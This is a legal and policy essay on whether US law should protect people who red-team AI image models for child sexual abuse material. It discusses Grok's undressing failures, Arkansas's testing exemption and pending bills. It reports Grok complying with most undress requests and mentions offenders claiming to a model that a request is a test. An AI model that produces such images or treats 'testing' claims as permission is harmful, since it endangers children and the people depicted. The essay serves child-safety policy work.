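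Outsiders had foreseen the problem. In August 2025, xAI released an image and video tool with a "spicy" mode. Common Dreams reported that a journalist's test soon showed the tool would make nude videos of Taylor Swift even if the user hadn't asked for nudity. The same month, 14 advocacy groups sent the Federal Trade Commission a letter asking it to investigate. They noted that the tool could make nude images resembling particular people. EPIC (2025), a privacy group that signed the letter, considered this especially harmful for celebrities and underage users. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog, says it also warned xAI that month that Grok was "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be exploited", according to Deepfake Watch.

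People inside the companies had seen it too. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin), reported that safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. From the spring of 2025, one person who worked on Grok's image generator often saw requests to "undress" someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. Much of this comes from anonymous sources, and the 90% figure is one person's recollection, but the account fits what outsiders found in August.

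xAI doesn't seem to have been trying very hard to prevent this. Its AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens, and Siddiqui and colleagues describe a company that loosened its rules on sexual material as Musk pushed for more usage. Then, in December, it built its editing tools into X, which is the kind of change that the Tech Coalition now treats as a reason to test again. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and blamed occasional failures on "adversarial hacking". That might explain the images on the dark web. It doesn't explain the flood on X, where users mostly just asked.

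X's restrictions seem to have helped. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* (2026) found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire fell from about half around the new year to under 10% by 13 and 14 January. Some of that fall may have come from X limiting the feature to paying users, or from the craze fading. xAI's separate Grok Imagine tool could still produce far more explicit material. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images remained on the platform, although researchers thought newer filters had reduced digital undressing. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, was still investigating in October, according to its *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026).

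This episode is not strong evidence for a safe harbour, although Pfefferkorn used it to argue for one. xAI could have learned nearly everything it needed by asking Grok to edit photographs of adult volunteers, and it already had its users' requests as evidence. If a company knows that its tool will undress adults and can depict children, it should assume that the tool will undress children too unless something specific prevents it.

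An illegal-output test would have helped to check whether anything did prevent it. Musk said that, in the US, Grok would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans". A company with that policy relies on its system to tell adults from children. It can lawfully test an age detector on ordinary photographs. Even the best detectors in the study by Creţu and colleagues missed at least 6% of the pictures with children in them. But nobody can measure how often the whole system gets the age wrong in sexual images without risking producing an illegal one.

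A company that blocks sexual images of everyone needs that test much less. Its testers can lawfully try to get adult nudity past the filter, which is a far closer proxy than glasses. If they fail, they have some reason to think the filter would also stop sexual images of children. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all blocked sexual requests in 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW*. Direct testing is therefore most needed at companies that choose to allow adult sexual content, and legislators may not be eager to help them.

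## Who could grant the protection: legislators, prosecutors or the president?

In 2025, Pfefferkorn told Mithani that the US government could protect testers in four ways. Congress could pass a law, the Justice Department could publish a policy or letter, the president could sign an executive order, or the department could make private agreements with individual companies. Only Congress could protect testers from state charges and civil suits as well as federal charges, and it has not done so.

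| Route | Whom it binds | How long it lasts | Does it stop state charges or civil suits? | Whom it could cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress | Federal prosecutors and courts, and the states if Congress overrides their laws | Until Congress repeals it | Only if Congress writes it to | Everyone who meets its conditions |
| Public Justice Department policy or letter | Federal prosecutors | Until the department withdraws it | No | Everyone who meets its conditions |
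| Executive order | Federal agencies, including the department | Until a president revokes it | No | Everyone who meets its conditions |
| Private agreement | The company and the department, or perhaps only the office that signs | As long as its terms provide | No | One company at a time |

### The 2022 policy on security research

The Justice Department's 2022 policy on good-faith security research is the obvious precedent for a letter on CSAM testing. In it, the department directed prosecutors for the first time not to bring charges for such research under the anti-hacking law, as Marañon (2022) reported in *Department of Justice Revises Policy for Charging Cases*.

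The Department of Justice defined good faith by both researchers' intentions and their conduct. Their only purpose must be to find or fix a flaw, and they must work in a way designed to avoid harming individuals or the public. They must also use what they learn primarily to make the class of device or service they tested, or the people who use it, safer.

Much of this would apply to CSAM testing, since a company could show that it tested its model to repair it and then did so. The requirement to avoid harm is harder to apply, because an image of a recognisable child may harm that child even if only the tester sees it. The definition also covers the information a researcher gains, but not illegal files, so a policy for CSAM would need its own rules on storing, reporting and deleting images.

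The department warned that claiming to do research is "not a free pass for those acting in bad faith", such as someone who looks for flaws in devices to extort money from their owners. Prosecutors should ask the department's computer crime section how to apply this rule. Prosecutors who want to bring a charge against the section's recommendation must first inform the Deputy Attorney General, and in some cases need the Deputy's approval.

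Internal review of this kind would also suit CSAM testing, but the reviewers would have less evidence to judge by. An extortionist has to demand money, which is good evidence of bad faith. Someone who generates CSAM for private use may do nothing that a tester wouldn't also do.

The department gave up little by adopting the policy. Lisa Monaco, then the Deputy Attorney General, said it had "never been interested in prosecuting" good-faith security research, and a Mondaq article called it unclear how far the policy changed the department's approach. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* suggested in 2024 that governments could use a similar statement to protect responsible red teaming of illegal content. A letter on CSAM might also do little more than describe how prosecutors already behave. But an attorney general would have to announce that some people may make CSAM without being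 charged, which is much harder to say in public.

### Why a charging policy is weaker than a statute

A charging policy does not change the law. Suppose the department published a letter in 2027, an engineer relied on it for two years, and a new attorney general withdrew it in 2029. The engineer's tests would have been crimes all along, and federal law sets no time limit for charges under section 2252A. The engineer could argue that the government should not punish someone who relied on its promise. Courts sometimes accept that argument, but mainly when an official has said the conduct is legal, rather than only promised not to prosecute it.

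The engineer would be much safer with a statute. Even if Congress later repealed the exemption, the Constitution's ban on retroactive criminal laws would still protect tests done while the exemption was in force.

Policies change. The 2022 policy replaced one from 2014, although that change helped researchers. A policy also would not stop a child who is recognisable in a test image from suing the company.

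The department can issue a letter quickly because it doesn't have to wait for Congress. It might reassure a company whose lawyers worry mainly about an overzealous prosecutor. It would do less for a company that fears what the next administration might do, or for an independent researcher who can't afford to argue about the letter in court.

Even officials who sympathise with researchers may not protect them. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Copyright Office and the Justice Department confirmed a gap in legal protection for AI research, but researchers still had no clear safe harbour. That gap concerned copyright and anti-hacking law, where helping researchers carries far less political risk.

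### Executive orders and private agreements

An executive order would have most of the same weaknesses. The president can tell the Justice Department what to prioritise but can't rewrite a criminal statute, and the next president can revoke the order. Mithani noted that Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive orders on AI within days of taking office. A report commissioned under one of those orders had already described the legal barriers to CSAM red teaming. The president can also pardon federal offences, but only after they have been committed, so a company could not obtain a pardon before it started testing.

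A private agreement between the department and a company could be far more precise. It could specify which models to test, who would test them, where the images would be stored and when staff would delete them. Courts often hold prosecutors to their agreements, but these normally settle past conduct. It is less certain that a court would enforce a promise about future crimes. The agreement would also have to bind the whole department, because one US attorney's office may not be able to commit the others.

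Pfefferkorn objected that private agreements don't scale. The department would have to negotiate with every developer separately, and again whenever a company's plans changed. Large companies with good lawyers and contacts in Washington would probably get agreements first, while a small developer or a university might never get one. Outsiders also might not know what the department had allowed.

### Why testers need both state and federal protection

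A state can't exempt anyone from federal law, so an engineer in Arkansas could satisfy the state's testing exception and still face at least five years in federal prison for the same image. The Vermont Legislature's *H.875* (2026) defines adversarial testing as a controlled exercise in collaboration with an AI developer, and any state exception that used this definition would have the same limit.

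If the Justice Department declined to charge an engineer, a state attorney general could still bring a case under state law. The Supreme Court has long allowed the federal and state governments to prosecute the same act, so even an acquittal in one court does not necessarily prevent a prosecution in the other.

Congress can override state law, but it should do so explicitly. An act that only exempted testers from sections 2252A and 1466A would leave state offences in place. Section 2258B, which protects companies when they report CSAM, has better wording to copy because it bars civil claims and criminal charges in federal and state courts.

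The president can't protect testers from state CSAM laws by executive order. In *Well, At Least the Anti-States’ Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws*, Pfefferkorn pointed out that executive orders "cannot require or forbid states to do anything". She was writing about an order of 11 December 2025 in which Trump asked officials to propose legislation overriding state AI laws, but told them not to propose overriding lawful state protections for child safety. A national exemption for testers would be meant to make children safer, but it would also weaken state CSAM laws, so the White House might be reluctant to propose one.

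### The politics of immunity

Pfefferkorn had heard some people on Capitol Hill object that making red teaming safer for AI companies would be "just helping Big Tech", which they thought deserved punishment. She saw this attitude as in direct tension with the drive to free AI companies from regulation.

The objection has some force, especially after Grok, because a company that released a careless product shouldn't be able to escape the consequences by calling its mistakes research. But a safe harbour for testing need not protect a company from claims over what its product does for users. It would mostly help employees who would otherwise risk prison, and it would give companies less of an excuse for not testing.

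A second political problem is probably the way people argue about child safety. Pfefferkorn, explaining why child-safety bills are hard to oppose, wrote that invoking child safety tends to shut down nuanced discussion, and that people who criticise even bad bills risk being called paedophiles. The same tendency could make a safe harbour hard to pass, because an opponent could describe it in one sentence as a bill that lets technology companies make CSAM.

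This may be why she chose the REPORT Act as her model. She and her Stanford colleagues had found that police struggled to pursue reports to NCMEC because companies could delete the evidence too soon. The act made companies keep the evidence for a year. It passed the House by voice vote and the Senate by unanimous consent.

Those procedures would suit a safe harbour bill because neither requires legislators to record their individual votes, but a single senator can block unanimous consent. The REPORT Act also mainly added to companies' duties, whereas a safe harbour would mainly relieve them of a legal risk. The Act is therefore a better guide to how long a safe harbour bill should be than to whether it would pass.

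In January 2026, Pfefferkorn called for immediate hearings, trying to use the attention on Grok. Stanford HAI said the hearings were meant "to scope" a legal safe harbour, which suggests that she did not expect Congress to have a text ready. The New York Times published her article under the headline "There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem". Four days later she told Landers, Cuevas and Craig, in *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*, that she wasn't sure it was as easy as the headline suggested.

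In its April 2026 blueprint, OpenAI also asks states to protect red teaming, as well as good-faith efforts to preserve evidence and develop child-protection technology. At the federal level, OpenAI wants protection for image-based red teaming and mentions the Justice Department, but doesn't specify whether the protection would come from a statute, a letter or tests run jointly with the department.

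OpenAI would deny protection to "negligent, reckless, or unlawful conduct". Excluding negligence and recklessness is reasonable, but excluding unlawful conduct could defeat the purpose of a safe harbour, which is needed because the test itself is unlawful. OpenAI presumably means conduct that is unlawful for some other reason, and a legislature would have to say so explicitly.

The blueprint includes friendly statements from NCMEC's president, Michelle DeLaune, and from the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah, who co-chair an AI task force. OpenAI is an industry co-chair of that task force. None of the statements mentions the safe harbour, so they aren't evidence that NCMEC or state prosecutors support immunity for testers.

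### What Congress and the Justice Department have done

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no US federal exemption for testing whether an AI system can produce CSAM. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute and MIT, reviewed US and English law in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, published in November. They found no federal or state exemption that allows approved organisations to do this testing, but they overlooked the one in Arkansas. The UK has enacted a testing defence, although it isn't yet in operation.

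The Justice Department doesn't appear to have a public policy or letter on CSAM testing either. OpenAI was still asking for federal clarity in April. The department could have made a private agreement with a company.

The federal bill closest to the subject is the *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July. It would require NIST, the US standards agency, to start work within 90 days on performance benchmarks for preventing models from generating CSAM and non-consensual intimate images of adults. NIST would also have to set up a voluntary test programme for vendors within 180 days. Federal agencies could not buy or use a model that failed to meet NIST's standards on such material, or that a federal court had found to have generated child pornography.

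Warner's bill would encourage companies to prove that their models are safe, but it gives testers no immunity, so it would not legalise the most direct test. It could even add to testers' legal risk, because it would ban tools designed and promoted to get around a model's protections against generating child pornography, with statutory damages of $50,000 and no exception for research. A company that sells red-teaming software might have to argue that its product falls outside the ban. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2026), the Senate referred the bill to its Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee on the day Warner introduced it and had taken no further action by August.

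An earlier bill, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, does offer protection, but for screening training data rather than testing models. Senators John Cornyn, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2025 to encourage developers to check their training data for known CSAM. According to Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), companies that follow NIST's voluntary best practices would get limited liability protection, so that they aren't punished for CSAM their web crawlers collected by accident.

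Under section 4 of the PROACTIV bill, "no cause of action shall lie or be maintained in any court" against a developer for detecting, removing or reporting CSAM in its datasets under the NIST framework. "Cause of action" usually refers to a civil claim, so the clause might not stop a prosecutor. It also covers images that a company finds, whereas a tester needs protection for images the test creates. Still, the bill offers companies legal protection in return for following a federal standard, and Congress could attach a similar offer to Warner's test programme. The bill was still in the U.S. Senate Commerce Committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025).

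The Safe Cloud Storage Act, which would protect contractors that store CSAM for the police, has got further. The U.S. Senate passed its version in May, and the House Judiciary Committee approved a companion bill 24–0 on 15 July (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

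## Which tests and acts should an exemption cover?

Legislators who want to protect testers have to decide which harms and acts an exemption covers, for what purpose and in what setting, and what testers must do afterwards. An engineer who relies on an exemption that is too narrow could still commit a crime halfway through a test, while an exemption that is too wide may legalise conduct that does nothing for safety. The exemption Arkansas enacted in 2025 is too narrow in some respects and too wide in others.

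### The choices a drafter faces

Testers need protection for output that is illegal to make or keep, which mainly means CSAM. An exemption for testing "harmful output" in general would be too wide, because a US company can already lawfully produce most of what its testers look for, such as dangerous advice or nude pictures of invented adults. But the exemption must cover everything the CSAM offences cover. If it covered only photorealistic pictures, a tester could lose protection because an obscene picture came out looking like a cartoon.

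Pictures of recognisable children are harder to deal with. They can hurt a real child, but a model can produce a recognisable face when nobody asked for one. It would make more sense to forbid testers from using a real child's photograph or name, and to protect testers if a likeness appears anyway, than to exclude all such pictures from the exemption.

An exemption that covers only generating an image is of little use. The engineer also has to type the request, look at the result, store it at least briefly and show it to whoever can repair the model, and federal law may treat each step as a separate offence. Most tests of a well-protected model end in a refusal, so the exemption has to cover attempts too. But if it protected every act "connected with" testing, a company could pass the images to other firms or train new models on them. A list of permitted acts is safer, with sharing limited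 to NCMEC, the police and the people repairing the model.

Lawmakers would have to decide separately how long testers may keep an image. Testers who have recorded the request, the model version and the result can usually repeat the test, so they have little reason to keep the image. However, requiring them to delete everything at once would conflict with federal law, which makes companies keep what they report to NCMEC for a year. The exemption could protect a sealed copy only for as long as the law requires one.

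The number of images also matters. The existing federal defence covers at most two, far too few to measure how often a model fails. The Tech Coalition distinguishes manual testing by experts from software that runs large volumes of prompts. The software is better for measuring a failure rate, but it could leave a company with thousands of illegal files. A drafter could limit how many images people may open or keep, rather than how many a test may generate.

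An exemption's purpose requirement needs careful wording because companies often test models both to protect children and to avoid a scandal. If safety had to be the only purpose, a prosecutor could use an email about bad publicity to argue that the exemption didn't apply. If the exemption covered any "research", it would protect people who were merely curious. It could instead require that testers intend to find or fix a weakness and that they send the results to someone who can fix it.

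A company computer with restricted access suits early tests of a model better than tests of a finished product, because the filters and editing tools around the model affect what users can get from it. The Tech Coalition warns that tests based only on laboratory conditions may miss emerging threats. An exemption could therefore allow tests of the live product, provided that only the testers can see the output.

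After a test, testers should have to log what they did and report any illegal images. A test plan written beforehand is much better evidence than an explanation given after an arrest. Police could waste time on large numbers of reported synthetic images. OpenAI recommends that companies bundle related files into one report and classify material as confirmed AI-generated, suspected or unknown. A company that made 300 images in a test could then send one report, marked as confirmed AI-generated, instead of 300.

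Legislators also have to decide what happens to a tester who breaks one of these rules. They could fine the company for careless records, and take the exemption away only from people who deliberately hide, keep or share images. That way an engineer wouldn't face prison over a missing log entry, but the rules would still deter people from keeping images.

### How Arkansas wrote its exemption

The Arkansas Supreme Court reversed Jeremey Lewis's convictions on 11 counts because the computer-generated images did not depict or incorporate the image of a child, according to Ankney in *Arkansas Supreme Court Reverses 11 Counts of Possession of Child Pornography*. Act 977 of 2025 then extended the state's child pornography law to AI images that an ordinary person would take for a real child, but not to drawings, cartoons, sculptures or paintings.

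The testing exemption was a late addition to the Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1877* (2025). Representative Stephen Meeks filed the bill on 20 March without an exemption or a definition of adversarial testing. Open States' *HB 1877* (2025) records a House amendment on 7 April and a Senate amendment on 9 April, after which the bill contained both. The Senate passed it on 10 April, and the governor signed it on 22 April.

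The enacted text of *Arkansas House Bill HB1877* (2025) has the same operative wording as the final engrossed bill, including a repeated "that is".

Trackers give different dates for when the Act took effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Bill to expand criminal offences related to child sexual abuse* lists it as in force from the day it was signed, while Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* and WashU Law's *Explicit Images* give 21 July. Arkansas laws normally take effect some time after the session unless they contain an emergency clause. This one doesn't, so a summer date is more likely.

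The Act defines adversarial testing as "red teaming or another activity or exercise conducted in a controlled environment" and in collaboration with an AI developer. Its aims are to identify potential bad behaviour and how it could occur, stress-test safeguards, and carry out other structured evaluation methods set out by NIST.

Most of this definition closely follows NIST's guidance on generative AI. But NIST said red teaming "often" takes place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers, and its glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* also includes "often". The Arkansas drafters left that word out, which turned a description of common practice into a legal condition.

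Grammatically, that condition could apply only to "another activity or exercise", in which case red teaming would need neither a controlled environment nor a developer. But the word "another" implies that red teaming is one such exercise, which suggests that the condition applies to it too.

The Act also doesn't define collaboration. A contract to test the developer's model clearly counts. An email granting permission may count, although giving permission is less than working together. A report that the tester sends afterwards probably doesn't, because the collaboration has to occur in conducting the test. The Act refers to "an" AI developer, not the model's developer, so on a literal reading a researcher could qualify by testing one company's model in collaboration with its competitor.

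The reference to NIST also creates problems. Because the Act joins the four aims with "and", a strict reader could require every test to include a NIST method, but the Act doesn't specify which one. As *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, by Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, explained, the guidance supplements a framework that is for voluntary use. The guidance describes red teaming by members of the general public as well as by experts, which is sensible for finding biased answers from a chatbot but hardly suitable for CSAM tests. Another NIST document refers to "human testers" in its definition of red teaming, which might exclude automated tests. Legislators who put voluntary guidance into a criminal statute should specify the exact passages they want.

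### The company and its employees

The exemption protects an "interactive computer service" for AI images that come from good-faith adversarial testing. The testing must aim to prevent, detect or mitigate the risk of AI systems producing such images. The Act takes the term "interactive computer service" from Section 230, where it includes any service that "provides or enables computer access by multiple users to a computer server". A company with a public chatbot would qualify. A company might not qualify if it only publishes models for download or hasn't launched a product yet, although testing before launch is especially valuable.

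The Arkansas exemption protects a service but doesn't expressly protect its engineers. Section 2258B, the federal protection for companies that report CSAM, expressly covers their employees, but the Arkansas drafters didn't copy that wording. There is still a decent argument that the exemption covers employees. A company can act only through people, so an exemption that left all of them exposed would achieve very little. The Act also withholds the exemption from "a person" who tests for personal or exploitative purposes, or for purposes unrelated to legitimate safety testing, which would be odd if no individual could have had the exemption in the first place.

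A prosecutor could reply that "person" in a statute often includes a company. Courts usually resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in favour of the accused, so the engineer would probably win, but that isn't much comfort to someone deciding whether to run the test. Adding "and its employees" would have removed the ambiguity.

In other ways the exemption is too generous. It depends only on how an image was made. A company that makes an image in a genuine test has no duty under the clause to log, secure, report or delete it. Read literally, the clause protects the company even if it later shares the image widely. Arkansas already had an offence of failing to report computer child pornography (Justia, *Computer Crimes Against Minors*, 2016), but Act 977 doesn't connect it to testing.

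The exclusion for personal purposes doesn't solve this problem, because it applies only to people who test for those purposes, not to those who test honestly and misuse the images later. An employee who took copies home should still lose the exemption, because they would no longer be acting for the company, but the drafters could have made this explicit.

The exemption applies when a test has generated an image, but it doesn't mention tests in which the model refuses. If prosecutors accused a tester of attempting to obtain an image, the tester could argue that it can't be a crime to attempt something the Act permits. That argument ought to succeed, but testers shouldn't have to rely on it, because refusals are the most common result of their work.

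### The offences left out

Act 977 amends four offences and adds the exemption to only two of them. A fifth offence, which the Act doesn't amend, could also apply to some tests.

| Arkansas offence | Conduct that could arise in a test | Testing exemption? |
|---|---|---|
| § 5-27-304, pandering or possessing | Soliciting, receiving, viewing, possessing or distributing an image | Yes |
| § 5-27-602, distributing, possessing or viewing | Making, viewing, possessing or distributing an image | Yes |
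| § 5-27-603, electronic facilitation of child sexual abuse | Entering a statement to solicit an image | No |
| § 5-27-605, computer exploitation of a child | Reproducing or reconstructing a child's image by computer | No |
| § 5-27-609, possession of sexually explicit digital material | Possessing a nude or sexual image | No |

The Act gives no reason for the difference. The testing exemption entered the bill alongside exceptions for police investigations and for online services that carry other people's content. All of these deal with who may handle an image, so the drafters may have been considering only the offences of possessing and distributing images.

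Even the two exempted offences have slightly different wording. Section 5-27-304 joins the exception for other people's content to the one for testing with "and", while section 5-27-602 uses "or". This looks like a slip, and a court is unlikely to require a service to meet both conditions, since an image from the company's own test would rarely be someone else's content.

Leaving out section 5-27-609 does little harm, because that offence is aimed at juveniles who share sexual pictures. Leaving out section 5-27-603 is a bigger problem. It covers a person who enters a "statement" into a computer for the purpose of soliciting sexual conduct with a child "or the visual depiction of the conduct", including an AI image. A request to an image model is arguably a statement that solicits a depiction. Legislators probably had advertisements and messages between offenders in mind, and may have assumed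 that a tester would never have the purpose the section requires.

Under *Ark. Code § 5-27-602*, a first offence of distributing, possessing or viewing the material is a Class C felony. Electronic facilitation is a Class B felony, which is more serious. The Act could therefore excuse a tester for the image but leave them exposed to the heavier charge for requesting it.

Section 5-27-605 makes it a crime to "reproduce or reconstruct" a sexually explicit picture of a child with a computer or other device, according to FindLaw's *Computer exploitation of a child*. If courts followed the Lewis decision, they would probably hold that the section doesn't cover a picture of an invented child, but they might well hold that it covers an altered photograph of a real one.

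### Four testers under the Act

Suppose that four people in Arkansas each use an image model to make an illegal image of an invented child.

Suppose a staff engineer tests her employer's public image model on an internal server, under a written plan. The setting and purpose meet the exemption's requirements, and the company is an interactive computer service. The collaboration requirement fits slightly awkwardly, because the developer is her own employer, but a court is very unlikely to conclude that the Act excludes in-house testing, the most common kind. The company is very likely exempt from the two main offences, and the engineer probably is too. Prosecutors could still try to charge either of them with electronic facilitation for typing the request.

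A specialist from a red-teaming firm who runs the same test under contract fits the definition of adversarial testing even better than the engineer does, because he is plainly collaborating with a developer. But he fits the exemption less well, since his firm probably isn't an interactive computer service. He can argue that he is acting for the service if he works on the developer's servers and under its direction, but that argument is much weaker if he runs the model on his own laptop. The developer might even have two grounds of protection for the images he sends it, as test results and as "content provided by another party", while he has none.

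Suppose a university researcher downloads a published model and tests it on a secure university computer without the developer's consent. She is probably not exempt, however careful her work is. Her university may well count as an interactive computer service, because the definition in Section 230 includes systems that educational institutions operate, but she isn't collaborating with a developer. She could argue that red teaming doesn't require collaboration, or that a colleague who modifies models is "an" AI developer, but neither argument is strong enough to justify risking a felony conviction.

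An offender who runs a downloaded model at home for sexual gratification should not be protected, even if he calls himself a red teamer. He isn't a service, nobody is collaborating with him, and the Act expressly excludes testing for personal purposes. The other conditions already rule him out, so the exclusion matters more for an employee with the same motive, who could meet all of them.

### Other states and the courts

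Arkansas may not be the only state with such an exemption. Mithani referred to exceptions for testing in "some states, like Arkansas", but didn't name another. Vermont's H.875 of 2026 has a similar definition of adversarial testing. Such exemptions are easy to miss because they take up only a few lines of a long criminal bill. Orrick's summary of the Arkansas law, for example, doesn't mention testing.

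Some older state laws have broader exceptions that weren't written with AI in mind. Ohio's, for example, covers material that people such as scientists and researchers use for a genuine scientific, educational, judicial or other proper purpose. It doesn't require a controlled environment or a developer's collaboration. That would suit the university researcher much better than the Arkansas wording, but courts would have very little guidance on what counts as an "other proper purpose".

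Neither Orrick nor Digital Policy Alert mentions a court decision on the Arkansas exemption. A court would normally have to interpret it only if prosecutors charged someone who claimed to be testing, and companies are unlikely to risk prosecution to get a ruling.

The closest warning is an Ohio case. Dean Boland, a lawyer and expert witness, altered stock photographs of two children into sexual images to show courts how hard it was to tell real pictures from manipulated ones. The children's guardians sued him under federal law, which has no exception for expert witnesses, and in 2012 a federal appeals court upheld a $300,000 award against him.

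## How could a bad actor misuse an exemption by posing as a tester?

Boland really was an expert witness, whereas the fear about a safe harbour is that offenders would pretend to have a professional reason for generating CSAM. Someone could pose as a tester in several ways, and an exemption would make some of these much more useful to an offender than others.

### Who has raised the fear

Mithani reported the fear in September 2025 but did not name anyone who held it. NCMEC, whose opinion would carry a lot of weight, did not respond to her interview requests.

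The US Justice Department raised a similar concern in 1983, when Congress considered a defence to child pornography charges for material with serious literary, artistic, scientific, social or educational value. In *United States of America v. Lawrence Charles Matthews*, federal appeals judge Motz (2000) recounted that the department opposed the defence as "an appealing loophole" for pornographers, who could put illegal pictures inside a supposedly scientific work. A postal official added that many offenders held respected positions, and that investigators had identified clergymen, teachers, psychologists and journalists among them. Congress did not adopt the defence.

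That proposal concerned the value of a publication, not the purpose of a test, but the same worry applies to testing. If a defence depends on having a respectable purpose, it will attract people who are good at pretending to have one. In 2022, the department gave a similar warning about security research.

British officials have emphasised the risk of misconduct by authorised testers rather than by impostors. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) suggests that a criminal offence punishable by a fine may be necessary for authorised testers who seriously break the safety conditions. In Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the minister, Lord Hanson, promises the House of Lords "strict mandatory operational safeguards". Ministers may have less reason to worry about impostors because the UK defence will protect only authorised testers.

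In *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025), the Internet Watch Foundation welcomed the defence in the British plan. In *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, it complained that permitting tests "is not the same as requiring them", which suggests it is more worried about too little testing than too much. The foundation isn't a neutral judge, because it expects to be one of the authorised testers.

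### Five routes

An offender could pose as a tester to a court, a company, a regulator, an employer or a model. The table shows what an exemption would change in each case.

| Route | Without an exemption | With an exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming after an arrest to have been testing | Possible, but no defence to the main federal charges | Could lead to an acquittal |
| Deceiving a company into granting access | Possible | Requests for access would seem more normal |
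| Setting up an AI company in name only | Possible, but gives no protection | Could give protection if being a company is enough |
| Getting hired in order to offend | Possible | Some jobs would involve generating illegal images lawfully |
| Telling a model that the request is a test | Possible | No legal effect |

An exemption would most help bad actors who claim, after being arrested, that they were testing a model. Anyone can already make this claim, but it is of little use because a good motive is no defence. A badly written exemption would make it a legal defence without requiring the offender to have done anything in advance.

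Deceiving a company takes more work. An offender might pretend to represent a research group and ask a developer for a version of its model without the usual filters. Today a developer has good reason to refuse a stranger who wants to test for CSAM, since the test would probably be a crime. If such tests became lawful, these requests would become routine, and some false ones would succeed. The impostor would still not be immune from prosecution if the exemption required a genuine safety purpose. A drafter would also have to decide whether the developer's staff should be liable. Punishing them for believing a convincing lie would be harsh, but if they never faced any consequences, they would have little reason to check who was asking.

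If an exemption depends on who the tester is, a bad actor could try to qualify by setting up a company in name only. Registering a company is cheap and usually doesn't require proof that it does any business. If the exemption covers developers and counts everyone who substantially modifies a model as one, an offender who adapts a downloaded model at home may qualify without lying. An exemption could avoid these problems by requiring something harder to fake, such as a product with real users.

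Someone who gets hired to offend is harder to detect, because they could truthfully tell a court that they have an employer, a contract and a test plan. Employers already run this risk with content moderators and police analysts, whose work involves viewing CSAM, but an exemption would create jobs in which people make it. Pixel Envy adds that AI companies often outsource what they call red teaming to contractors in developing countries, so a company may know very little about the people who type the requests.

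Checking purpose doesn't help much against an insider, because nobody can see what an employee feels about the work. Employers can make it difficult to take images away, require a second person to be present and compare the logs with the test plan. An employee who followed all these rules might still have a sexual motive. The Arkansas exemption would exclude that person in theory, but a prosecutor would have almost no way to prove the motive.

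Telling a model that a request is a test doesn't change whether the request is legal. An exemption also shouldn't make the model more likely to comply, because a developer can give its testers special accounts or a separate copy of the model instead of training the public version to comply with people who say they are testers.

### Why a pure good-faith test is the most exposed

Under a pure good-faith test, anyone can qualify without doing anything beforehand. A court decides later what the person's purpose was. It can tell little from the images themselves about why someone made them, so it relies largely on evidence that the accused created or could have created.

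*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* also relies on judging researchers' conduct afterwards. That is reasonable for promises not to sue researchers or close their accounts, because a company that wrongly spares someone can usually tolerate the mistake. But a court that wrongly acquits someone of making CSAM may leave an offender free to do it again.

Whether an impostor can use the exemption to avoid conviction depends largely on the burden of proof, meaning who has to persuade the court. Suppose police find 300 illegal AI images of invented children on a freelance programmer's home computer. He says he was testing a downloaded model. His computer contains a one-page test plan, dated two weeks before the first image, and a spreadsheet that lists the model version for 40 of the images. He never contacted the developer or NCMEC, and says he was waiting until he had finished. Suppose,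 for illustration, that the jurors think there is a 40% chance he is telling the truth.

If a jury thinks there is a 40% chance that the accused acted in good faith, the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof. An accused who must prove good faith normally has to show that it is more likely than not, so the jury convicts him. If the prosecution must disprove good faith beyond reasonable doubt, the jury acquits him, because a 40% chance is far too high for a conviction.

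Suppose 100 defendants have exactly this evidence, and 40 are honest testers and 60 are offenders. Juries would convict all 100 if the accused had the burden of proof and acquit all 100 if the prosecution had it, so they would either convict 40 honest testers or acquit 60 offenders. Shifting the burden changes who benefits from the jurors' doubt, but it doesn't help them tell the two groups apart.

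The burden of proof also affects how much effort an impostor needs to make. Courts avoid expressing reasonable doubt as a percentage, but if a 10% chance of innocence were enough for an acquittal, a fake plan and a half-finished spreadsheet might be sufficient. Getting past 50% would probably take evidence from somebody else, such as an engineer who received the results and used them to repair the model. An honest tester can arrange this fairly easily, while an offender would need an accomplice or would have to do some real testing.

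Putting the burden of proof on the accused therefore protects better against impostors, and it has precedents. The defences in section 2252A work this way, as does the main English defence for people who possess or distribute such images. But it is much worse for testers. A company employee with good records would probably win, though only after being charged, and an honest researcher who kept poor notes could go to prison.

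A legislature could reduce the problem by making the exemption depend less on the tester's purpose. It could, for example, also require testers to report every illegal image to NCMEC within a week. The freelance programmer would then lose the exemption whichever side had the burden of proof, because he reported nothing. An offender who wanted the exemption would have to either give NCMEC the evidence and then delete the images, or report some and hide the rest, which investigators could prove from the files. An honest but disorganised tester might also lose protection, but that seems acceptable if the rule is clear and small lapses lead only to a fine.

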